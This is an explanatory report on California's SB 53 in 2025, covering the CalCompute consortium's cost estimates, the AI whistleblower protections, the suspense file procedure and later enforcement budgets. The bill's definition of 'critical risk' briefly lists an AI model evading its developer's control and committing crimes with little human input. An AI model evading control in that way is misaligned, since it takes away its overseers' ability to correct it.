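# The California Senate Appropriations Committee's review of SB 53 in 2025

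## What was SB 53 when it reached the committee, and what does the committee do?

On 21 April 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee placed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), Senator Scott Wiener's bill on artificial intelligence, on its suspense file. The committee holds costly bills on this list until it decides them all on a single day. It released SB 53 on 23 May, and the full Senate passed the bill 37-0 on 28 May.

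The bill that the Senate considered in spring 2025 covered much less than the law it became. It combined a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute with protections for employees of the largest AI developers who report serious dangers. The versions of 27 March and 23 May did not require companies to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to the state, the duties for which the law is best known. Those were added later in the Assembly, the Legislature's other house. The first Assembly amendments date from 8 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative tracking page, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the expanded bill on 29 September.

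### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener had carried a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to test their most advanced AI systems (those costing over $100 million to train) for the ability to cause critical harm, and to put guardrails in place against it. The bill also included CalCompute and whistleblower protections, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

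In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, and that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The same day, the California Governor's Office named three people to help produce such an analysis (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024): Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis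 "patently absurd", and said he looked forward to engaging with the governor's group the following year.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), as filed on 7 January, consists of one sentence. It declares an intent to pass legislation that would establish safeguards for frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on that group's findings. A declaration of intent costs nothing, and the printed bill was marked "Fiscal Committee: NO".

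Wiener replaced the placeholder with real provisions on 27 February. Both halves of the bill were in place by 5 March, when AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws and proposals, collected its copy. The governor's experts published their draft report on 18 March (California Governor's Office, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025). The draft helped the bill. Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group and one of SB 53's sponsors, welcomed its recommendations on whistleblowers and outside auditing as key provisions of SB 1047. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, praised the whistleblower section as "light-touch" and friendly to innovation in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. But Wiener had already taken the idea of whistleblower protections from his own vetoed bill. The final report, which the California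 Governor's Office (2025) released on 17 June, came too late for the Senate.

### Two halves and two definitions

The first half would have created a temporary 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to write a framework for the CalCompute cluster, but not to build it. The argument for public computing power was that universities can no longer keep up with industry. In its staff analysis of the 27 March version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted a newspaper report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips that run AI models, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68.

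The second half would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a "critical risk" or false statements about how the company manages one. California already protects workers who disclose a violation of the law. The bill's sponsors argued that this is not enough because the AI industry is nearly unregulated, so dangerous conduct may be legal, and employees who report legal conduct have no protection.

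In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that back it most closely, while its author is a legislator. SB 53's sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047.

The reach of the bill's whistleblower provisions depended on two definitions. A "developer" was anyone who had trained a foundation model, an AI model built on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, using computing power that cost at least $100 million. Salaries and other expenses did not count toward that threshold. Once a company had met it with one model, its employees could also report risks from its other foundation models.

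A "critical risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model, or its storage or deployment of one, would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage to money or property. The harm had to come about by one of four routes:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
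- conduct by a model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it, where the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence (or soliciting or aiding such a crime);
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Both tests are narrow. An engineer who feared that an ordinary product fault would injure a thousand people would be protected only if the fault fitted one of the four routes. The $100 million threshold closely resembles the one Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, but the obligations had changed. A company above the threshold would have owed its staff certain protections but would not have had to test its models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described SB 53 as a "slimmed down version" of the failed bill.

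### Through the policy committees

Two policy committees took up the bill before Appropriations did. The Governmental Organization Committee approved it 13-0 on 25 March, with two members not voting. Those voting for it included Brian Jones, the Senate's Republican leader, as well as Laura Richardson and Aisha Wahab, who also sat on the Appropriations Committee. Wiener agreed to two small amendments, under which members of the consortium would serve unpaid, with their expenses covered, and the consortium would dissolve after delivering its report. The committee's staff, whose analysis appears on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, left the whistleblower provisions to the Judiciary Committee.

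That committee passed the bill 13-0 on 8 April without discussing it. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025) shows the chair, Thomas Umberg, reading out SB 53 as item 17 on the consent calendar, a batch of uncontested bills that a committee approves together without debate. Its place there was surprising for a successor to SB 1047, but the committee's staff recorded no opposition and sixteen organisations in support, including Oakland Privacy and Redwood Research.

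### What a fiscal committee does

The Appropriations Committee is the Senate's fiscal committee. It considers what a bill would cost, while policy committees consider whether the bill is a good idea and whether its wording works. The committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025-26 require bill authors and witnesses to speak about fiscal impact and allow them to discuss policy only to answer a question from the chair or another member.

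Under Senate Rule 28.8, the chair can send a bill straight to the Senate floor without a hearing if she finds that it has no significant fiscal impact. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025) for 21 April list 24 bills sent to the floor this way.

For the rest, the committee's rules require a bill to go onto the suspense file if its fiscal impact reaches either of two thresholds in any single fiscal year. One is $50,000 from private funds or from the General Fund, the tax money that pays for most state programmes. The other is $150,000 from special funds, which the state sets aside for particular purposes. Fiscal impact includes lost revenue and "cost pressures", meaning spending that a bill does not order but makes likely. The committee counts a pilot project at the cost of running it statewide, and it may not subtract any income that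 a bill would bring in.

At this scale, $50,000 is a very low threshold, less than the yearly cost of one state employee in many posts. Bills that ask an agency to do something new normally go to the suspense file, so a bill's placement there is almost no evidence of how the committee regards it.

The committee had seven members, including its chair, Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced, and its vice-chair, Kelly Seyarto, a Republican. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 21 April listed 63 measures, 62 of them candidates for the suspense file. Under the rules, authors are expected to present their bills even when the bills are obviously headed for the suspense file, but they may waive the presentation by writing to the chair by the Thursday before the hearing. Every author with a suspense candidate had done so. Caballero explained the empty witness table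 by saying that the hearing was "about the budget, not about the merits of the Bill".

SB 53 takes up a few lines of the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Caballero noted that Wiener had waived presentation, then asked for witnesses in support and in opposition. Nobody came forward, not even the sponsors, and no senator had a question. The bill moved to the suspense file without objection, which the official results record as a 6-0 vote. The public could have spoken, as a line of supporters did the same morning for one of Caballero's own bills, on training officials to recognise repression by foreign governments.

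### The day of decisions

A bill then waits on the file until suspense day, which comes once in May and once in August. The committee has four choices, according to the lobbyist Chris Micheli's *Four Actions by the Appropriations Committees on Suspense Measures* (2023). "Do pass" sends the bill to the floor unchanged, and "do pass as amended" sends it there with changes. A bill that the committee "holds" goes no further that session. The newest category, the "two-year bill", also stops for the year but may return the next.

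Being held is a real risk for AI bills that ask for public money. In 2023 Senator Steve Padilla proposed a California AI Research Hub, which several state agencies were to set up together, and the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held the bill on its own suspense file. On 23 May 2025 the Senate committee stopped 29 per cent of the 432 bills on its list, according to CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state government. It kept a few of those bills alive for the following year.

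Critics object mainly to how the committee reaches this number. Lawmakers settle the outcomes in private, and the hearing is a rapid reading of results with little explanation. The file lets them quietly kill controversial bills, or do a favor for a powerful interest group, in the name of saving money. Complaints come from both parties. Jones called the process "anti-democratic" after the May hearing. Corey Jackson, a Democratic Assembly member whose child tax credit bill had died on suspense, used the word "corrupt" in an interview for an April report on the file by CalMatters (2025). He said that authors often cannot find out who stopped their bills. The previous summer, some Democrats had accused the Newsom administration of inflating cost estimates to sink health bills it disliked. The administration said its figures were accurate.

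The case for the suspense file is that a legislature with a fixed amount of money should compare its spending proposals. If the committee ruled on bills week by week, early bills would have an advantage over better ones that came up later. *Suspense file*, an explanatory page from CHBRP, the university programme that analyses health insurance bills for the Legislature, describes the aim as judging costly bills collectively, against available revenue. Caballero gave the same reason on 21 April, when she said the committee would look at the full budget alongside the bills. Mike Gatto, who once chaired the Assembly's committee, described his job as cost-benefit analysis for the state and said it had made a number of his colleagues very upset.

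The two positions are compatible, because the committee could decide on the bills in a single day, which makes comparison possible, and still explain its decisions. The Senate committee was still using the same procedure in May 2026 under a new chair, Sabrina Cervantes, when it stopped 90 of 332 bills (CalMatters, 2026).

Lorena Gonzalez, another former chair of the Assembly's committee, rejects the charge of secrecy, arguing that anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and respond to them. She is partly right about SB 53. The committee's staff estimated the bill's cost in a fiscal analysis dated 18 April, three days before the hearing. But on 21 April the members did not publicly explain how they would weigh that cost against the other bills on the file.

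## What did the committee expect CalCompute to cost?

The fiscal analysis of 18 April listed one cost. GovOps expected to spend $2.5 million to $7.5 million from the General Fund on the consortium that would plan CalCompute, according to the text on CalMatters' page for the bill. The committee's staff reported this range without adding their own estimate. They left it unchanged when they revised the analysis on 23 May to mention the courts' workload, and the Senate's floor analysis repeated it a few days later.

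All of this money was for producing a report. The committee did not estimate what the cluster would cost, and the bill left that estimate to the consortium.

### The consortium and its report

The Secretary of Government Operations would have chosen eight of the 14 members. The President pro Tempore, who leads the Senate, and the Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen three each. Members had to be technical experts or come from labour organisations, public interest groups, other state departments where necessary, or research institutions such as the University of California (UC) and the national laboratories. The spring bill set no quota for any of these groups. The Assembly later dropped the state departments and gave each remaining group a fixed number of seats, so the later law provides for four academics, four technical experts, three labour representatives and three advocates.

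GovOps had to send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The report had to survey existing computing platforms in California, estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and suggest possible sources of funding. It also had to recommend who would govern the cluster and how to decide which people and projects could use it. It had to include an analysis of the state's technology workforce, advice on giving priority to existing public employees, and a description of any deals the consortium proposed with companies or other outside bodies. This was a lot of work for 14 volunteers to do in a year, which helps to explain why GovOps planned for paid staff and consultants.

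The bill required CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train its users. That wording seems to rule out the cheaper option of renting capacity from a commercial provider and sharing it among researchers. The consortium also had to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster at UC, which could then accept private donations for it. The Judiciary Committee's staff did not list UC among the bill's supporters in April, but UC had joined them by 23 May.

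In the Governmental Organization Committee, Wiener had accepted two limits on the consortium. Its members would be unpaid, and it would dissolve after its report. The second limit probably reduced the expected cost more. Paying 14 part-time members would have added little to an estimate of this size, but a consortium with no end date could have needed staff every year.

### What the range covered

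GovOps expected to pay for a team to develop and manage the project, outside experts, and staff time for research and strategic planning. The total depended on the scale of the framework the consortium would develop. The analysis does not describe a small or a large framework, even though the top of the cost range is three times the bottom. The bill specified the report's topics but not the size of the cluster or the level of technical detail, so GovOps may have had in mind anything from a policy paper to something close to an engineering plan.

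For comparison, GovOps asked for $3.58 million in 2026 to open an Office of Civil Rights, according to the April agenda of Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5. The request covered the office's first year, with ten staff and $750,000 for contractors. The low end of the CalCompute range, $2.5 million, is about 70 per cent of that sum, and the high end, $7.5 million, is more than double it. The high end seems generous for one report unless the report included detailed technical design. Even the low end is 50 times the General Fund threshold for the suspense file, so the bill was almost certain to be sent there.

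The cluster would have cost far more than the plan. An opinion article in CalMatters (2025) supporting CalCompute described New York's equivalent, Empire AI, as a $400 million initiative. That is more than 50 times the top of GovOps's range. California could have spent less than that by building a smaller cluster, and donors might have paid for some of it.

It is debatable whether the committee should have mentioned the cluster's cost. The committee's rules count cost pressures as well as direct costs, which is a reason to mention it. But the Governmental Organization Committee's staff had pointed out in March that the bill "does not establish CalCompute", and the Legislature could have read the consortium's report and done nothing. Any figure would also have been a guess.

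However, an analysis can list a cost pressure without a precise figure. In May the committee's staff described the burden on the courts as unknown but potentially significant, and they could have written the same about the cluster. The bill named a preferred host for CalCompute and required the platform to be fully owned. Its sponsors wrote that SB 53 would "set in motion" the cluster, which is close to the definition of a cost pressure. On balance, the analysis should have included a line about it. Senators would then have known that the cost might eventually exceed the $7.5 million, though the bill's route through the committee would have been the same.

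### A plan that needed its own appropriation

Under its last clause, the CalCompute section would take effect only if the Legislature appropriated money for it in a budget act or another measure. If SB 53 became law, the section would be added to the Government Code, but GovOps would not have to staff a consortium or submit a report until lawmakers passed a separate bill with the funds. Passing SB 53 therefore did not commit the state to any spending on CalCompute.

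The clause was already in the text that AGORA collected on 5 March, before any committee had heard the bill, so Wiener did not add it to get the bill through Appropriations. It applied only to CalCompute, so the whistleblower protections would take effect whether or not the Legislature provided any money.

A condition like this makes a bill easier to vote for. Senators could support public computing in principle and put off the harder question of whether it deserved money more than other programmes did until the budget negotiations. But CalCompute's supporters would have to win both the vote on the bill and the funding in the budget.

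The clause also kept the deadline at 1 January 2027, however late the money came. As an ordinary bill, SB 53 could not take effect before January 2026, so the consortium would have at most one year, and less if the appropriation was delayed.

### The August revision

The Assembly's fiscal committee took up SB 53 on 20 August 2025. By then, the Assembly had added major new duties for AI companies. The estimate had also changed, although the CalCompute report still had the same contents and deadline. The table compares the Senate committee's figures with those in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

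| | Senate committee, April and May | Assembly committee, August |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps's estimate | $2.5 million to $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Staff's own estimate | None | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars |
| Members' expenses | Not mentioned | Thousands to low tens of thousands of dollars, on top of GovOps's figure |
| Running CalCompute at UC | Not mentioned | Unknown but potentially significant, with donations possibly covering part |
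| Building CalCompute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

GovOps could not provide a breakdown of its $2.5 million figure. It expected to use contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated a range that starts well below GovOps's figure, which suggests that its staff doubted the figure, although they did not explain why. Senate staff repeated the August figures in September, when the bill came back for a final vote.

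The upper figure of $7.5 million had disappeared without explanation. GovOps may have settled on the smallest version of the project as the deadline approached. But it could not itemise its estimate in August, so it probably had not based the April range on an itemised budget either. The April range is best read as a rough indication that planning would cost a few million dollars.

An outsider who thought $7.5 million too high had nothing to check it against, which weakens Lorena Gonzalez's argument that anyone can respond to the cost estimates. The Assembly analysis mentions the similar consortium in SB 1047 but gives no cost for it. There is no evidence that the Newsom administration, which includes GovOps, inflated this estimate, though some Democrats had accused it of inflating such estimates. The bill survived, and GovOps's later estimate was lower.

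### After the bill became law

The CalCompute section became part of the Government Code when Newsom signed SB 53, but no funding followed. In March 2026 a status table from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, listed the appropriation as "Pending" and the appointments as on hold until then. In May the coalition's website described the consortium as not yet appointed.

The Legislature passed the 2025-26 budget in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, but that timing doesn't fully explain why the budget didn't fund CalCompute. The same budget provided $1.5 million a year for another new GovOps body, the California Education Interagency Council, on condition that the bills creating it were completed, and Newsom signed those bills later. Lawmakers could have funded CalCompute the same way.

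For 2026-27, Newsom requested money for a part of SB 53 other than CalCompute, an annual review of the law's definitions that the Assembly had added to the bill. His proposal would give the Department of Technology one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to do the review, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April. The department's first report is due on the same day as the consortium's, and according to the proposal, the department would miss that date without the money. The subcommittee's staff recommended approval.

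Neither this agenda nor the Assembly subcommittee's, five days later, lists any request for CalCompute. Besides the Office of Civil Rights, GovOps sought $4 million a year that spring for the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to improve university teaching. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, recommended rejecting the Learning Lab request, in part because the state expected deficits in later years. A request for CalCompute would have faced the same budget pressure.

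The agendas list proposals, and lawmakers could have added money before passing the final budget. Even if they had, a consortium funded at the start of the fiscal year in July 2026 would have had only six months to write its report. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the consortium had members or had met, and the report was due in less than four weeks.

In May 2026, the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database, still contained the original deadline. The deadline and the funding condition are in the same section, so on a plain reading, GovOps would not break the law by missing the deadline while the section remains unfunded. An appropriation in 2027 would activate a duty to report by a date that had already passed, so the Legislature would probably need to set a new deadline.

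Private groups have started some of the work in the meantime. The UC CalCompute Coalition is researching each of the report's required subjects and inviting people to apply for nomination to the consortium. A nonprofit that calls itself CalCompute has sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund for its own "framework report", which it describes as due to the Legislature. The nonprofit says it is not a government agency, and its report would not be the one the law requires.

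## How would the whistleblower rules be enforced, and who would pay?

In spring 2025, the whistleblower half of SB 53 would have cost the state little because employees would have enforced it themselves by suing. The Senate Appropriations Committee listed only one cost for it, court time, and added that only on 23 May. The bill did not include enforcement by the Attorney General, which costs much more, until July.

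### Danger without lawbreaking

The sponsors had pointed out a gap in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking. In older industries that covers most safety hazards, because a serious hazard usually violates some regulation. But an engineer who reported that an AI company was releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon might have no regulation to cite.

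Employment contracts widen the gap. In a letter that the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted in April, the bill's sponsors wrote that companies commonly require broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law does not explicitly protect. The staff also argued that most public bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models from outside, so they depend on insiders to tell them what is wrong.

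The March text did not quite match the sponsors' complaint, because it barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected disclosure but did not mention contracts. A standard agreement that every employee signs is probably a policy, but a company could have argued that terms it had negotiated with one person were not. By 8 July the bill also barred contracts that prevented protected disclosures.

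### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protected a developer's employees, broadly defined. In AGORA's copy of the text, collected on 5 March, "employee" includes corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who help assess or manage risk. The whistleblower clauses in that copy match the Judiciary staff's account of the 27 March version.

The drafting was rough in places. Contractors and advisers were covered only if they dealt with the risk of "critical harm from covered models", a phrase left over from SB 1047 that SB 53 did not define. The text also described a contractor as a firm and certain managers of that firm, so it was unclear whether a self-employed safety tester was covered.

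An employee could report to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to another employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list did not include journalists, legislators, or other state agencies. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the report revealed a critical risk or false statements about the management of one. An employee who was mistaken would still be protected if the belief had been reasonable.

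Developers would also have to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. Anyone who used it would receive a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Companies would have to work out how to send these updates to anonymous reporters. Officers and directors would see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any whom the employee had accused.

An employee needed only a good-faith belief that there was a critical risk to use the internal anonymous reporting process, which was a lower threshold than the one for protection from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore report it anonymously and have no protection under the bill if managers identified them. The process covered only critical risks, so a developer didn't have to accept anonymous reports about false statements.

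Finally, developers had to tell employees about these rights, by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to each employee once a year and getting an acknowledgement. None of this would have cost the state anything, and it probably would not have cost the developers much. According to the sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes.

### A dismissed engineer

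In a hypothetical case under the proposed rules, an engineer at a company that counts as a developer finds in tests that a new model gives detailed, accurate help with making a nerve agent. Her manager decides to release the model anyway. She calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and six weeks later the company fires her, citing missed deadlines.

In her lawsuit, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, a standard known as "preponderance of the evidence". The report does not have to be the main factor. An email in which her manager complains about the call would probably be enough, but the six-week gap alone might not be.

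If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the company. It must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the call. That standard is considerably higher than hers, so the engineer wins if the evidence on this point only slightly favors the company. Written warnings about deadlines from before the call would help the company.

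The whistleblower has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe the company's activities posed a critical risk, not that the model was dangerous. The company's lawyers would probably focus on this point, because the definition of critical risk is demanding. They could accept all her test results and still argue that the results gave her no good reason to expect more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

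A lawsuit can take years, so the bill let an employee ask a court for a temporary injunction in the meantime, such as an order returning her to her job. The judge had to grant appropriate relief if there was reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. The judge also had to consider whether the company's treatment of her would deter colleagues from using their own rights when deciding whether an order was just and proper. An appeal normally suspends enforcement of an order in California, but the bill made an exception for these injunctions, so the company could not delay her return by appealing. It could still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim of retaliation.

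If a whistleblower won her case, the court could make the company pay her reasonable attorney's fees. That would make it easier for someone without a salary to find a lawyer willing to sue a wealthy company. The text did not mention back pay or damages, although other parts of California employment law might have provided them.

### What the Attorney General could do

The Attorney General had a small role. The office could receive an employee's disclosure and already ran the hotline that the engineer called. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the office to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The identities of the caller and the employer stay confidential during the initial review.

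The Legislature designed that hotline for reports of possible lawbreaking and of companies failing in their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 would have opened it to reports of dangerous but legal conduct. The Attorney General would probably have had nowhere to refer such a report, because no state agency was responsible for regulating critical risks from AI. The report might still have alerted federal officials or persuaded legislators to act, but no one in state government could have used it to order the company to withdraw its model.

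Neither AGORA's copy of the bill nor the Judiciary staff's account of the 27 March version includes a civil penalty, a power for the Attorney General to sue developers, or a duty to investigate what employees reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee therefore listed no cost for the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads. Extra hotline calls would have taken some staff time, but there would not have been many because few companies had spent $100 million on computing power for a single model.

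Leaving enforcement to employees cost the state little, but it worked best where an employee had suffered a clear injury, such as losing a job. If a developer never set up the anonymous process or never sent the yearly notice, no single employee would have lost much, and the bill made no official responsible for pursuing the company. An employee might still have sued, since the clause on attorney's fees applied to any violation of the section, but few people would sue their own employer over a missing notice.

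### The cost to the courts

In its revised fiscal analysis of 23 May, the Senate committee added an unknown but potentially significant cost pressure on the courts. The right to sue predated the amendments adopted that day. The March version of the bill already contained rules on the burden of proof in civil actions, on injunctions and on attorney's fees, and Judiciary staff had described it in April as authorising lawsuits.

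The amendments widened the protections, so the committee's staff may have expected more cases. Or they may have left the courts out in April by mistake and corrected the omission in May. The wording does little to show which explanation is right, because the committee uses it for very different bills. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 747 (Wiener)* (2026), a January analysis of a bill that would let people sue government officials for violating their constitutional rights, also lists "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the trial courts. A bill like that could produce far more lawsuits than one protecting the staff of a few AI companies.

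The Assembly Committee on Appropriations said in August that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour. At that rate, a five-day trial with six hours in court each day would cost about $30,000, and five such trials in a year would reach $150,000, the suspense file's threshold for special funds. Pretrial hearings would add to the total, but many employment disputes settle before they reach a courtroom. SB 53's whistleblower cases would probably have cost the courts less than $150,000 in most years.

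The state also would not have been charged for each case, because California does not fund its courts according to their workload. Additional cases take judges' time from other cases and strengthen the argument for giving the courts more General Fund money later. Both committees therefore treated the cost as a pressure. For scale, the 2025-26 budget put $82 million a year from the General Fund into the Trial Court Trust Fund for court operations.

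### The July amendments and the August estimate

The version of 8 July would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days, and the Attorney General's office to review those reports. Only the Attorney General could sue for the new civil penalty, and its amount was unspecified, according to the 16 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The version of 17 July set maximum penalties from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and whether the developer knew about the violation. It also required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report.

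The California Department of Justice (DOJ) told the Assembly's fiscal committee that carrying out the bill would cost about $1.1 million in the 2025-26 fiscal year and $2 million in every year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff in the department's Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. DOJ said it could not cover these costs from its existing budget and would need a new appropriation.

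These costs are ongoing, so they would soon exceed the $2.5 million that GovOps then expected to spend once on the CalCompute consortium. DOJ's total would reach $3.1 million by the end of its second year, in June 2027, and would be above $7.5 million, the top of GovOps's April range, by 2029-30. DOJ's costs were therefore the largest lasting cost of SB 53 to the state, but the Senate's fiscal committee could not have counted them in the spring because the duties behind them did not yet exist.

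Most of DOJ's estimate had little to do with whistleblowers. The Assembly committee's staff noted that the department might face further costs for enforcing the whistleblower protections, but that the bill did not clearly specify who was responsible for enforcing them. They also expected the state Labor Commissioner, who handles workers' complaints against employers, to have unknown but potentially significant costs.

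The July amendments explain why DOJ appears in the August estimate but not in the Senate's. They don't fully explain why the same is true of the Labor Commissioner. The March text already mentioned administrative proceedings over retaliation. It also allowed a temporary injunction to last through the review of a citation under Labor Code section 98.74, which governs citations that the Labor Commissioner issues. The Senate committee could have listed an unknown cost for the Commissioner in the spring, as it did for the courts. This is a clearer omission than DOJ's, though the amount may well have been small.

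### What the state planned to spend in 2026

Late amendments to the bill moved the reporting of safety incidents from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, which leads the state's response to disasters. The Attorney General kept the power to enforce the civil penalty, according to the digest on CalMatters' page for the bill. In his 2026-27 budget, Newsom requested General Fund money for three departments to carry out the law.

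| Department | New positions | 2026-27 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 8 | $2,204,000 | $2,137,000 |
| Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Technology | 1 | $360,000, plus a manager's pay | The manager's pay |

According to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026), DOJ staff would review whistleblower complaints, report on them to the Legislature every year and enforce the law's requirements. The department expected to spend $250,000 on technical consultants to help with its investigations. The Office of Emergency Services would set up one system for reporting safety incidents and another for developers to confidentially submit summaries of their risk assessments. The Department of Technology's manager would coordinate with the other agencies and lead the yearly review of the law's definitions.

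The three requests add up to about $3.2 million in 2026-27, not counting the manager's pay, and about $2.8 million a year after that. Enforcing and administering SB 53 would cost more every year than the $2.5 million GovOps estimated for the whole CalCompute report.

DOJ asked for eight positions, the same number as in August 2025, even though Emergency Services had taken over the incident reports. The request is not necessarily inflated, because the final law still required DOJ to review whistleblower complaints, and its August figure may not have included all the work of enforcing whistleblower protections. But the transfer increased the state's costs by adding $618,000 a year for Emergency Services, an expense missing from the earlier estimates because the amendments came so late, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March.

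Taxpayers would cover DOJ's costs for SB 53 through the General Fund. The same agenda shows that Newsom proposed enforcing another new AI law, AB 853, with money from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from the state's consumer protection cases. AB 853 requires companies to disclose when AI has created or altered content, and enforcing it would cost about $1.2 million a year.

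The Senate's budget proposals included no court funding specifically for SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's agenda for 28 May 2026 lists 23 items for the judicial branch, and none is tied to SB 53. One provides $4.25 million a year to carry out a different 2025 law, and another adds $70 million a year for general trial court operations. This is consistent with the courts handling a small number of whistleblower cases within their general funding.

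The same agenda proposed approving the requests from DOJ and the Office of Emergency Services in full, as did the Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. Each document set out what its house wanted in the final Budget Act, and both houses agreed with the governor on these two items.

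## What changed on 23 May 2025, and how did the Senate vote?

On 23 May the California Senate Appropriations Committee took SB 53 off the suspense file and sent it to the Senate floor with amendments. The result was "do pass as amended", 6-0, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025* (2025). Kelly Seyarto, the Republican vice-chair, voted in favour with the committee's five Democrats. Megan Dahle, the other Republican, did not vote.

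The amendments widened the whistleblower protections and left the CalCompute plan as it was.

### A hard day for costly bills

The committee passed 307 of the 432 bills it decided that day and stopped the other 125, according to *California Legislative House of Origin Suspense File Details* (Micheli, 2025). Eleven of the 125 could return the following January. The committee was somewhat stricter than in the previous spring, when it stopped 25.5 per cent of its list. It stopped 47 per cent of Republicans' bills and 23 per cent of Democrats', so as a Democrat's bill, SB 53 had reasonable odds of passing based on party alone.

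California faced a $12 billion budget deficit. CalMatters reported that Newsom had proposed a $322 billion spending plan earlier that month, with a 3 per cent cut to public universities and significant cuts to Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Caballero said that the committee "had to make difficult choices" to reduce costs. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's fiscal committee, said it was not a year for "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments". SB 53 proposed a new state body and a computing cluster, preferably hosted by one of the state's public university systems. But the state would not have to pay for either until lawmakers separately approved the money.

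The committee published its decisions without reasons, and its decisions on technology bills varied.

| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | CalCompute and AI whistleblowers | Passed 6-0 |
| SB 11 | Artificial intelligence technology | Passed 6-0 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Passed 5-0 |
| SB 7 | Automated decisions in employment | Passed 5-1 |
| SB 52 | Algorithms that set rents | Passed 5-1 |
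| SB 238 | Workplace surveillance tools | Passed 5-1 |
| SB 295 | Collusion through pricing algorithms | Passed 5-1 |
| SB 384 | Price-fixing algorithms | Passed 5-1 |
| SB 420 | Automated decision systems | Passed 4-1 |
| SB 44 | Neural data from brain-computer interfaces | Held |
| SB 366 | AI in employment | Held |

SB 420 covered much more of the economy than SB 53. It would have required impact assessments for "high-risk" automated systems in business and government, according to Senator Padilla's office. It would also have given people the right to know when such a system was making decisions about them and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human reviewer.

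6-0 votes were common on 23 May, including those on a property tax exemption for disabled veterans and a bill on court fees, but they were less common among the technology bills. Seyarto probably cast the single vote against each of the 5-1 bills, since no other Republican seems to have been voting, so his support for SB 53 was not a formality.

### What the amendments did

The committee did use amendments to save money that day. According to the California Chamber of Commerce, it removed language from SB 630 that would have more than doubled the state's film tax credit, and returned the credit to $330 million a year.

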